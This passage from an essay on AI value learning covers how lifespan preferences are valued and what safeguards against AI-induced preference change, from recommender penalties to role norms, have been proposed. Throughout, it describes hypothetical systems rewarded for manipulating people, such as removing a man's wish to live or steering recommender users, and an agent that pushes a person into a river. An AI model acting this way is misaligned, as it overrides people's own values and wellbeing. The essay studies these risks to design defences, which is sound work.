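| The same person without the dread | 25 | 30 | Gamble |

A learner that explained every choice by the curve would misread the man's refusal, which came from his fear of death, and infer that k is below 88. If it settled on k = 40, it would value his second sixty years at 6.9, when they are worth 60 to him. It might then deny him an expensive therapy that would give him those years.

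After the treatment, the learner would see him accept the gamble and infer that a long life had become worth more to him, although he valued the years exactly as before. If the system were rewarded for the value of the lives it looked after, relieving his dread would appear to raise the value of a 120-year life from 38 to as much as 120. The system would then have an incentive to treat people for fear, because correcting its own mistake would increase its reward.

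A better question would leave out imminent death. Suppose the man can have 38 healthy years for certain, or an even chance of 20 or 60. If he values every year equally, the gamble is worth 40 years to him, and he takes it provided he dreads only imminent death. If later years are worth less to him, with k = 40, the certain years are worth 24.5 and the gamble 23.4, so he refuses. In this example, asking both questions can distinguish fear of imminent death from diminishing value.

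These gambles can't separate diminishing value from a dislike of risk, since a cautious person might refuse both. To tell them apart, the learner would need choices that don't involve chance, such as how much discomfort someone would accept now for an extra healthy year at 60 or at 100. Even then, a woman of 20 may accept little discomfort for the year at 100 because she can hardly imagine it. A reader of Ngo's later essay objected that the woman's wish for ten more years might be just as strong once she was 100. Ngo replied that her view at 20 must still carry some weight if her preferences about her own life count at all. They disagree about whether earlier or later preferences have authority, which gambles can't settle.

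### Replacing one long life with two shorter ones

If later years are worth less, it may matter whether the same number of years goes to one person or to several. Total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, implies that people are replaceable, in that a death is no loss overall if a new person with equal welfare takes the dead person's place.

Suppose the population can't grow, so that a new person can be born only when somebody dies. One life of 120 years then takes the place of two successive lives of 60. If every year counts equally, both options total 120 and a total utilitarian is indifferent. With k = 40 measured from birth, the two shorter lives total about 62 and the long one about 38, so a total utilitarian prefers that the first person dies at 60 and someone else is born. Ngo points out that this follows if the later years of the long life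 are worth less than the years a new person would have had, even if those later years are still good.

Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* describes a similar case from the philosopher Peter Singer, who imagined a pill that slows ageing in a world with a stable population, so that half as many people are born. Russell Blackford, a critic of Singer, calculated that a billion people living 150 years at 4.5 units of happiness a year would have 675 billion units in total. Two billion people living 75 years each would match that total at 4.5 units a year and exceed it at 4.6. Even a very small decline in yearly happiness would therefore count against the pill, because it would make the total lower than it would have been without the pill.

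Ngo also cites Anders Sandberg's argument for longer lives, which is that a smaller share of each would be wasted on childhood and final illness. If ten years of every life are worth nothing, two lives of 60 have 100 good years between them, while one life of 120 has 110. The long life is therefore worth more if all the good years count equally. But with k = 40 the two shorter lives are worth more, by about 57 to 37, and the long life is worth more only if k is above about 300.

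In *How much life does a man need?*, Lewis uses this kind of reasoning to argue that life extension is immoral, because the universe can support only a limited amount of lifespan and extra years add more value in new lives than in existing ones. The argument depends heavily on that limit, since if longer lives don't take anyone's place, extending them adds value however quickly the value of each extra year declines. Ngo doesn't expect a fixed population to be a real constraint until long after people have become posthuman.

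MacLean also favours turnover, for other reasons. He compares two worlds of equal population, one where everyone lives 80 years and one where everyone lives 100. The first has room for a quarter more births, and he thinks younger people and immigrants would make it livelier. But he doesn't regard people as containers for welfare. He would save a baby rather than let her die and have her parents replace her with another child, because they love her and because her potential and future projects matter in themselves.

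### What the person who dies has lost

Most people would rather extend existing lives than replace those people with new ones, even when total wellbeing is the same. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius, 2008) compares two outcomes in which every year of life is equally good. In the first, five billion people live for 100 years, and then another five billion live for 100 years. In the second, the original five billion live for 200 years. Arrhenius thinks many people prefer the second because the original five billion are worse off in the first than they could have been, while the people who are never born in the second aren't worse off, since they don't exist.

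The strictest person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist anyway. On this view, with k = 40, letting the first person live from 60 to 120 gains 6.9, and the welfare of the possible new person counts for nothing. Ngo rejects such views because they can easily endorse human extinction, as long as it doesn't harm anyone already alive.

Arrhenius considers a milder view, Comparativism, which counts everybody's welfare but also treats an outcome as worse if people are worse off in it than they could have been. With k = 40, replacement produces 24.1 more points of total welfare but harms the first person by 6.9 points. Longer life is therefore better only if each point of harm counts for about 3.5 points of welfare, on top of the welfare already lost. With a steeper curve, the harm is smaller and each point of it would have to count for more.

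John Broome supports longer lives in a different way, by setting a level of welfare that a new life must exceed to make the world better. He subtracts this level from the value of each life, so two lives lose twice as much as one. In the example, the long life is better if the level is above 24.1. But a good life lasting 37 years has a value of 24.1 when k = 40, so adding a happy person who would die at 36 would make the world worse. Arrhenius shows that such views can imply that adding people who suffer terribly is better than adding a larger number of people whose lives are good but fall below the level. He rejects both Broome's view and Comparativism.

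Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*, agrees that extending a happy life seems better to many people than creating a new one, and that a fully compelling justification is hard to find. He offers a new account that also covers animals and humanity as a whole. A value learner therefore has no agreed theory that explains when this common intuition should apply.

Jeff McMahan's account of time-relative interests, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), offers another interpretation of the curve. He holds that how much a person's future matters to them now depends partly on how closely memory, character and plans connect them with their later self. Suppose every future year is equally good, but a woman's connection to her life t years from now shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/k). Weighting each year by that connection and adding up the results gives the same formula, k(1 − e^(−T/k)). The curve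 may therefore reflect her weakening connection to later years that would still be fully worth living for the person she becomes.

The difference appears when she reaches 80. At 20, with k = 40, her interest in the years from age 80 to 140 is only 6.9. At 80, when those years are about to begin, it is 31.1. A system that fixed the lower figure when she was 20 would badly underestimate what she stood to lose at 80. On this reading the years themselves are equally good, so the total utilitarian loses the reason to prefer replacement. A person who doesn't exist yet also has no present interest in being born.

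McMahan's account has the awkward consequence that a newborn's death is less bad for it than a 20-year-old's death is for her, because a newborn has hardly any psychological connection with its adult self. MacLean disagrees, and thinks a baby's survival usually matters for the same reason as a young adult's.

Labukt (2025) goes much further in *A Philosophical Metabolism Problem*, arguing that people have little or no basis for self-interested concern about their distant future because the body keeps replacing its matter. A learner that accepted this would have grounds to ignore most of a person's later years, even if she cared about them deeply. Few people would want a system to act for them on such a contested argument.

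### Changing how quickly the value falls

So far k has been fixed, but if the curve describes what people prefer, someone could change it. A system might encourage people to take up projects that last for centuries, which would raise k, or persuade them that a good life is over by 60, which would lower it. On McMahan's reading, the system could also weaken people's interest in their own future by making them change faster.

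| Value of k | One life of 120 years | Two lives of 60 years | Share of the maximum reached in 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 99.8% |
| 40 | 38.0 | 62.1 | 77.7% |
| 1,000 | 113.1 | 116.5 | 5.8% |

A system that added up value would have reason to raise k. Raising one person's k from 40 to 1,000 makes a 120-year life worth 113, far more than the 62 from replacing that person at 60. If the new people also had a k of 1,000, replacement would still be better, but by only 3%. The strong case for replacement therefore depends on assuming that nobody can change how much people enjoy their later years.

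If the system instead scored the share of what people could want that they actually got, it would prefer a low k. With k = 10, a person gets nearly everything by age 60, so the system could stop paying for medical care then and still score almost perfectly, whereas with k = 1,000 its score at that age would be under 6%. As with the garden and statue fanatics, the choice of units determines how the system would change people.

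Raising k isn't always kind either. It might mean helping a retired teacher find work she loves, or making her forget the books she has read. Lowering k saves money and makes an early death seem like a smaller loss, much as removing someone's preference to go on living would.

### How long people say they want to live

Surveys of desired lifespan seem to offer simpler evidence. In 2013, Pew Research Center asked Americans how long they would like to live and let them name any age. The median answer was 90, and life expectancy at the time was 78.7. About 69% named an age from 79 to 100, 9% wanted to live past 100, and 14% wanted to live to 78 at most. Statista's *Average number of years U.S. adults expected and wanted to live* reports a 2022 survey in which adults under 40 expected to live to 81.3 on average and wanted to live to 89.4.

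On the curve, every additional healthy year adds some value, so a person who valued life this way would never name a finite age if extra years were free and healthy. People who name 90 must have some other reason, most obviously that they expect to be ill, so their answers don't prove that life after 90 is worth little.

Health makes a very large difference to how long people say they want to live. *People Support Living Longer If It Means Remaining Healthy* quotes researchers who asked 1,000 people to choose between living to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. When respondents were promised that only the mind or only the body would stay young, 65.3% chose 85. When they were promised both, 797 people chose 120 or more, and 53.1% of those, or about 423 people, chose an unlimited life. Most of the short answers were apparently due to people's beliefs about their future health, not how they valued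 healthy years.

The numbers also depend on which answers were offered. Someone who wanted to live to 95 had to choose between 85 and 120, so a change from 85 to 120 may exaggerate how much longer people wanted to live. Pew's respondents could answer 95, but they had to imagine what their health would be.

David Ekerdt and colleagues interviewed people in three cultures and found them reluctant to name a desired lifespan, according to Medical Xpress' *People say they want to live longer—if in good health* (2017). They wanted longer lives only if they stayed healthy. Fight Aging!'s *Asking the Right Question* (2017) quotes the researchers' observation that in earlier surveys many people refused to answer or didn't know, and those who did answer tended to pick ages at five-year intervals. An answer of 90 may therefore be a round number chosen on the spot, so a learner shouldn't treat it as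 a plan.

National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* reports that 64% of Americans would accept a shorter life free of physical and mental decline over a longer one with frailty. This shows that they would give up some frail years, but it doesn't show what they would give up for healthy ones. A system that used this result to justify ending care for a healthy woman of 90 would be applying a view about frail years to healthy ones.

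The evidence on age is less clear. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *How Long Do You Want to Live?* reports a telephone survey of over 1,600 American adults below retirement age, more than one in six of whom would prefer to die before 80. It found no sign that this preference depended on age, gender or education. But the survey left out older people, so it can't show what people want once they reach old age. A single survey of older people can't show this either, because people who were least keen to live long may be more likely to have died already.

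The same number also means different things at different ages. A woman of 30 who says she wants to live to 90 wants 60 more years, while a woman of 89 who says so wants one. If the younger woman reaches 89 and then says she wants to live to 95, her preferences may have changed, or she may have found that old age is better than she feared.

If good health is guaranteed, a person's wish to live to 120 is reasonable evidence that she wants the years between 90 and 120, but it doesn't show how much she wants them. Someone with k = 40 and someone who values every year equally would both choose an unlimited life if they had to give up nothing for it. To estimate k, a learner would have to see what each would give up for later years, in choices that involve neither imminent death nor a gamble. The learner should also accept that a woman who says at 30 that she wants to live to 90 has the right to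 choose a different age when she reaches 90.

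## Proposed safeguards against altered preferences

If a system lets a woman revise at 90 the age she named at 30, it has to follow some changes in what she wants. It should also gain nothing by causing those changes. Researchers have proposed several safeguards meant to meet both requirements.

The example of the man who fears death is a useful test of each safeguard. Before the treatment that removes his wish to live, he rates a long life at 30 and an early death at −60. Afterwards, he rates a long life at 10 and an early death at 40.

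### Fixed reference points

The simplest protection is to have the system serve preferences it can't have altered. These could be the preferences people would have if AI had never affected them, the ones they had on a chosen date, or an average of their preferences over a long period.

Designers who want preferences unaffected by AI can exclude some kinds of influence fairly easily. If a system has addicted someone to heroin, terrified them or lied to them, designers can usually see the damage and ignore the resulting preferences. But most influence does no such damage. Parents, schools, friends and laws shape what every child grows up to want, and there is no neutral upbringing that would reveal what people want without these influences. The closest might be a childhood among hunter-gatherers, but their cultures also differ widely.

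Designers could instead estimate what people would want in a world without advanced AI. But something would have to explain why that world had no advanced AI. If people had banned it, they would probably be more cautious than we are, and their caution would affect their other preferences. Imagining a world with AI systems that tried to leave people's values alone wouldn't help either, because AI can affect people just by existing. Chess programs, for example, have changed how people play chess and what they think of the game.

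Using the preferences people held at a chosen date requires less guesswork, because people leave records. If the date were just before AI systems became far more capable than people, designers could consult surveys, videos and much of the internet. However, these records would become less useful over time. Few people in the 2020s have thought carefully about copying minds into computers or choosing their children's temperaments, and a system serving people in 2200 would have to rely on those hasty opinions even if such decisions had become ordinary. It would also preserve prejudices that later generations might want to abandon.

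Averaging preferences over everyone who has ever lived would give less weight to any single generation, since only about one in 14 of those people is alive now. But most of the others lived before modern science, and the system would find it hard to work out what many of them wanted, such as people living in North America near the end of the last ice age.

A moving average, which covers only recent years, lets preferences develop but doesn't stop anyone from steering them. Suppose a system gradually weakens the frightened man's wish to live over 20 years, so that his rating of the early death rises steadily from −60 to 40 while his rating of the alternative falls from 30 to 10. By his current ratings, the early death becomes the better outcome after 15 years. By an average of his last 20 years of ratings, it becomes better after about 26. The average delays the switch by about 11 years, but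 a system that plans far enough ahead could wait that long.

Designers could also let the system follow people's current preferences but penalise it for moving too far from the reference point. They would then have to decide how strong to make the penalty. If it is weak, large changes may still be worth making, and if it is strong, the result is lock-in.

Anyone choosing a reference point would also have to decide whether later generations could change it. If nobody can change it, people may have to live indefinitely with a choice made before they were born. If people can change it, a system could influence them until they change it.

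Setting the reference date before the treatment existed would keep the frightened man alive, but it would also override his great-granddaughter's wishes if she came to accept an early death without anyone influencing her.

### Estimating how preferences would have drifted

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a reference point that moves as people change. They estimate how someone's preferences would have developed without a recommender system, which chooses the posts, videos or products people see, and penalise the system for shifting preferences away from that estimate. Some of the same researchers later included this idea in their eight rules, calling it Natural Shifts Reward.

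The method starts with records of what a recommender offered people and what they chose. A neural network uses a person's history to estimate their next preferences, and a formula much like the Boltzmann rule turns the estimate into a prediction of their next choice. The network learns by comparing its predictions with what people chose. Designers can then test a new recommender before releasing it. They let it make an offer, have the network predict the person's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

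To represent how a person's preferences develop naturally, Carroll and colleagues would ideally have used someone who could see all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody has data on such a person, so they used a recommender that picks content at random, which at least isn't designed to steer people.

The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum of three scores, which measured how well its content suited people's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had if offered content at random.

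The researchers tested the method on simulated users because they needed to know the users' true preferences. Each user's preference was a direction on a dial, and everyone started near 130 degrees. Users moved towards preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy more easily. The researchers deliberately made users choose more predictably around two other points on the dial, so that a recommender could earn more reward by moving them there.

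The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs, in which the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random offers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans further ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
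| Plans further ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned further ahead scored highest under users' current preferences, by moving most of them towards the same part of the dial. Its content scored below zero under the preferences users would have had with random offers. The penalty made its content suit those preferences much better, but lowered its score under current preferences by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this reduction as slight, though a company that depends on engagement might disagree. The increase in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise it.

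A real company can't read its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained recommenders on the network's simulated users. The penalised recommender still did much better, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. But the network overestimated how well the unpenalised recommender's content scored by the preferences users would have had with random offers, giving 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. A company that relied on this estimate would have thought its recommender was mildly good for users by that standard when it was bad for them.

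These results show that the method can work when designers know roughly how people choose and have suitable data. They don't show how well it would predict the preferences of real people, which depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what they expect a recommender to offer. The reference point is also debatable, since a random feed can also influence preferences.

The same three-part sum applies to the frightened man's ratings. If he would have stayed afraid without the system, treatment followed by an early death scores 40 − 60 − 60 = −80, while the long life scores 30 + 30 + 30 = 90. If his wish to live would have faded anyway, the long life still scores higher, 50 to 20. A high enough rating can outweigh the penalty. If the man would otherwise have stayed afraid but the treatment made him rate an early death above 210, the system would choose the treatment.

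The penalty protects him as long as the system can predict what he would have wanted without the treatment, and the treatment doesn't make his wish to die too strong.

### Ignoring the route through a person's preferences

A penalty makes influence more expensive, but the system may still gain from it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the gain altogether. A system's action can affect its reward by two routes:

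- action → state of the world → reward
- action → person's preferences → reward

A system scored on how well it satisfies a person's preferences can raise its score by changing the world to suit them or by changing the preferences themselves. An ordinary system does whichever raises the score more. Farquhar and colleagues propose scoring each action only by its effect through the state of the world, so that any effect through changed preferences doesn't count. They recommend leaving out effects through anything "delicate", meaning that designers can't easily say what state it should be in and that deliberate interference could easily do harm. A person's preferences usually meet both conditions.

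The designer picks a default action, such as doing nothing, and estimates how the person's preferences would develop after it. The system then uses those preferences to score all its possible actions. An action may still change the person's preferences, but that change no longer affects the action's score. Armstrong and colleagues proposed a similar fix for learning systems.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way, along a riverside path, would earn 10, but someone is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent scores its plans as though the person will still be on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. But if the person ends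 up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. The researchers think this is often what designers would want, because the agent adapts to events but has no reason to cause them.

The method removes the effect on preferences only from the scoring, so the system's actions can still change a person's preferences as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a simulated recommender that served ten types of user, who became more interested in any topic they saw. Their method removed the incentive to narrow users' tastes. It slowed the change in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more because they showed people the same topics more often.

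Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influence from many directions, but they say stability seems hard to prove. Rahman and colleagues found that people's values shifted briefly after conversations with AI models instructed to stay neutral, which gives some reason to doubt that stability.

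The scores are also hard to work out because they combine the world that would follow from the system's actual action with the preferences that would follow from the default action. No experiment can produce both for the same person, but designers could simulate a default policy, use a rule for how preferences usually change, or assume that preferences will stay as they are. In the recommender test, all three reduced the drift by similar amounts, though simulating a default policy did slightly better.

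A system trained this way would have no reason to remove the frightened man's wish to live, but if something else removed that wish, the system might let him die, just as the agent takes the shorter route once the path is clear.

### Judging how the change happens

The safeguards so far compare a person's preferences with a reference point, so they treat a change caused by reading a book the same as one caused by taking a drug. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* instead distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change. One plausible test of legitimacy is self-determination, the degree to which the person directs the change.

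Someone who takes up meditation to become less afraid of death, reads its critics and can stop at any time is largely directing the change, unlike someone whose assistant quietly stops mentioning plans for the future, even if both end up equally calm. The test uses information that the eight rules leave out, so it could allow Diana's trainer to nudge her to exercise if she had asked for the nudges, and still rule out what the system did to Bob.

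An investigator could measure parts of self-determination by checking whether a person knew about an influence on their preferences, heard the arguments against it, could refuse it and can still reverse it. But there is no agreed way to combine the answers into a score, and someone could do well on every check without having chosen the values that guided their decisions. For example, a woman whose employers taught her to prize success at work may direct every step of her career without having chosen that ambition.

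It is even harder to measure whether a system has prevented legitimate change, because a change that never happened leaves no record. If an assistant agrees with a man for 30 years and he never reconsiders his views, an investigator would have to estimate whether he would have reconsidered them without the assistant. Measuring people's values can also cause harm. Just as a woman who runs for pleasure may start judging each run by the numbers on her watch, a person who has to describe their values precisely for an AI system may stop exploring what else they could value.

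Under the self-determination test, a system may not secretly remove a frightened man's wish to live, or keep him afraid if he makes an informed decision to get help with his fear.

### Limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran try to express requirements like these mathematically. Their system is meant to improve a person's well-being, but only through policies that stay within certain limits on how the person's preferences and beliefs develop. They set out five requirements and leave many of the details to designers.

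| Requirement | What it asks of the system | What designers must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the person's urges, goals, commitments and values below a limit | How to separate and compare these |
| Reflective endorsement | Keep the person's dissatisfaction, looking back at the end, below a limit | When the end is, and which alternatives to consider |
| Bounded influence | Keep the person's preferences close to those they would have under a baseline | The baseline, the measure of distance and the limits |
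| Epistemic integrity | Don't make factual errors that affect preferences worse on average | What counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep more of the person's options open when unsure what they want | How to measure those options |

Bounded influence is the most direct safeguard against altered preferences. The system compares the preferences it expects the person to have at each time, θ_t, under its own policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

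Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t under π], E[θ_t under π₀]),

where d is a measure of distance and E is the expected value. The total of Δ(t) over time must stay within a budget, and Δ(t) must never exceed a maximum, δ_max. The baseline depends on the system's job. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing its effect with that of a human tutor, which would avoid penalising it for changing students at all.

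One weakness of the formula is that it compares expected preferences, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose the baseline leaves the frightened man's rating of an early death at −60, and the system takes an action equally likely to move it to 40 or to −160. The expected rating is still −60, so Δ(t) is zero, although his rating is certain to change by 100. A designer could fix this by measuring how far each possible rating is from the baseline and then averaging those distances.

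Kanwal and Tran also describe the maximum as a limit on how fast preferences change, but the formula limits how far they may be from the baseline at any time. Limiting distance protects better against slow manipulation, but it would also eventually stop a system from helping someone make a large change they wanted.

A single maximum would also protect some people less than others. Suppose the system measures only the change in how someone rates an early death. If the frightened man's two ratings move steadily towards their post-treatment values, he stops preferring the long life once his rating of an early death has risen by 75 points, so any maximum below 75 would preserve his choice. But a depressed woman who rates the long life at 12 and an early death at 8 could change her mind after a rise of only 5 points, so a maximum of 50 would not protect her.

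The other requirements don't fill this gap reliably. Reflective endorsement relies on the preferences people have at the end, so a treatment that left the man glad he had taken it would pass. Epistemic integrity would stop the system from lying to him about his future, but the system could still give him a one-sided picture by reciting accurate facts about frailty in old age and never mentioning that many old people enjoy their lives. It would meet the requirement if his individual beliefs became no less accurate.

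Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring beliefs about the future with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A patient who died within five years would score 0.81 if she had given herself a 90% chance of surviving that long, and 0.04 if she had given herself 20%. Preferences are harder to measure because a system has to infer them from behaviour and words. A trial could compare people who use an assistant with people who don't, but it would show only the average effect, not how much the assistant had changed any one person's preferences.

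Asking people about their preferences can also change those preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that people may come to value an option more because they chose it, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. A man who had never thought about living to 150 might therefore form a preference by answering a question about it.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their choice of requirements reflects value judgements and that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone whose preferences already come from addiction or discrimination. They also argue that systems with more influence should meet stricter requirements, so a simple navigation app would not have to model its users' whole outlook.

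The proposal could protect the frightened man by limiting how far the system may change his preferences, but designers would have to set the limit with more vulnerable people in mind.

### Norms that belong to a role

All of these safeguards still use preferences to decide what the system should do or to set limits on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning AI systems with norms suited to their social roles. A tutor, a medical assistant and a general-purpose assistant would have different norms, and the people affected would negotiate and agree on them.

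Human professions already work partly this way. A doctor still owes a patient proper care even if the patient has become too depressed to want it. Similarly, an AI medical assistant could have a norm against making patients indifferent to illnesses it could treat. Changing a patient's preferences wouldn't change the norm, so the assistant couldn't avoid providing care that way. It would still need to know what patients want, because respecting their informed decisions would be another of its norms.

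Agreeing on norms is difficult because the frightened man, his daughter, his doctors and the insurer paying for his care may all want different ones. Someone who shared MacLean's view that 80 years is a full life might accept a limit on treatment that a woman hoping to reach 120 would reject. The negotiators could let individual patients decide some of these questions, but then the assistant would again have a reason to influence what patients choose.

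AI systems could also influence the agreement itself. If they advise the negotiators, or talk every day to the people the negotiators represent, these systems could help produce the norms that they will later follow. The process would then be riggable even if no individual user could change the result. Supporters can reply that public negotiation is slower and easier to watch than a private conversation, so opponents have a better chance of noticing and resisting the influence.

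Fixing the norms permanently would prevent this, but professional norms sometimes need to change. In the mid-twentieth century, many doctors thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, which most doctors would now consider wrong. A medical assistant with permanent norms from that time would still hide diagnoses.

Role norms would protect the frightened man if the people who set them put patients' lives ahead of cheaper care and kept that priority even when the system could persuade them to change it.

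### Values rooted in human evolution

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes a standard that doesn't depend on negotiation. It defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved as a social species. These include what individuals want for themselves and shared instincts that help groups cooperate, such as a sense of fairness. Persuading people or giving them drugs wouldn't change this standard, because it depends on inherited tendencies that most people share. Genetic engineering could change those tendencies, so designers who wanted to rule that out would have to base the standard on the human gene pool at a particular time.

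The standard gives only a partial ordering, ranking some outcomes but not others. It clearly counts human extinction as terrible, but it doesn't settle how a society should balance individual freedom against cohesion. The system would also need much better evolutionary psychology than anyone has now. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* acknowledges that the field is immature and that its hypotheses are easier to propose than to test.

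Evolved preferences can also harm people in modern conditions, as when a taste for sugar and fat leads to diabetes. For such cases, the proposal returns to a limited form of coherent extrapolated volition, based on what people would want if they knew more and had evolved somewhat further. This is reasonable for sugar, but it brings back the difficulties of idealised reflection. Those difficulties could arise often, because new technology will keep putting people in situations they didn't evolve for.

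Some readers of the proposal object that evolved values conflict with one another and include drives for status and dominance. One adds that these values favour a person's own tribe, whereas concern for all humanity is recent. The reply is that the definition covers only values shared by the great majority, and that in a world with nuclear weapons people should treat the whole species as their tribe. Treating the species this way may be good advice, but the advice comes from thinking about modern conditions, so evolved instincts alone don't provide it.

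The proposal could also preserve tendencies that people would rather lose. If parents could safely edit their children's genes to remove the tendency to see wartime enemies as less than human, many might want to. Under a standard tied to today's gene pool, that tendency would still count as part of human values even after nobody had it.

A looser version could accept genetic changes to people's values as long as the altered people could still survive and compete as hunter-gatherers. It might allow an edit that let people dehumanise only those who had dehumanised others first, because the edited people could still defend themselves. It would reject an edit that made people gentler but easier to conquer. This limits how far people can alter their own values, but it is unclear why success in Stone Age conditions should decide which values count.

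A value's evolutionary origin can also be a reason to doubt it, as in the debunking arguments that Dale and Saad discuss. The proposal avoids part of this dispute by describing what humans value without claiming that they are morally correct to value it. But designers still have to explain why a system should serve inherited tendencies that people, after careful thought, would rather change.

The wish to stay alive is a strong candidate for an evolved value, so this standard would probably stop the system from treating the frightened man so that his death becomes acceptable. But it might also stop the system from easing a dying patient's dread, unless it classed that dread as harmful in modern conditions.
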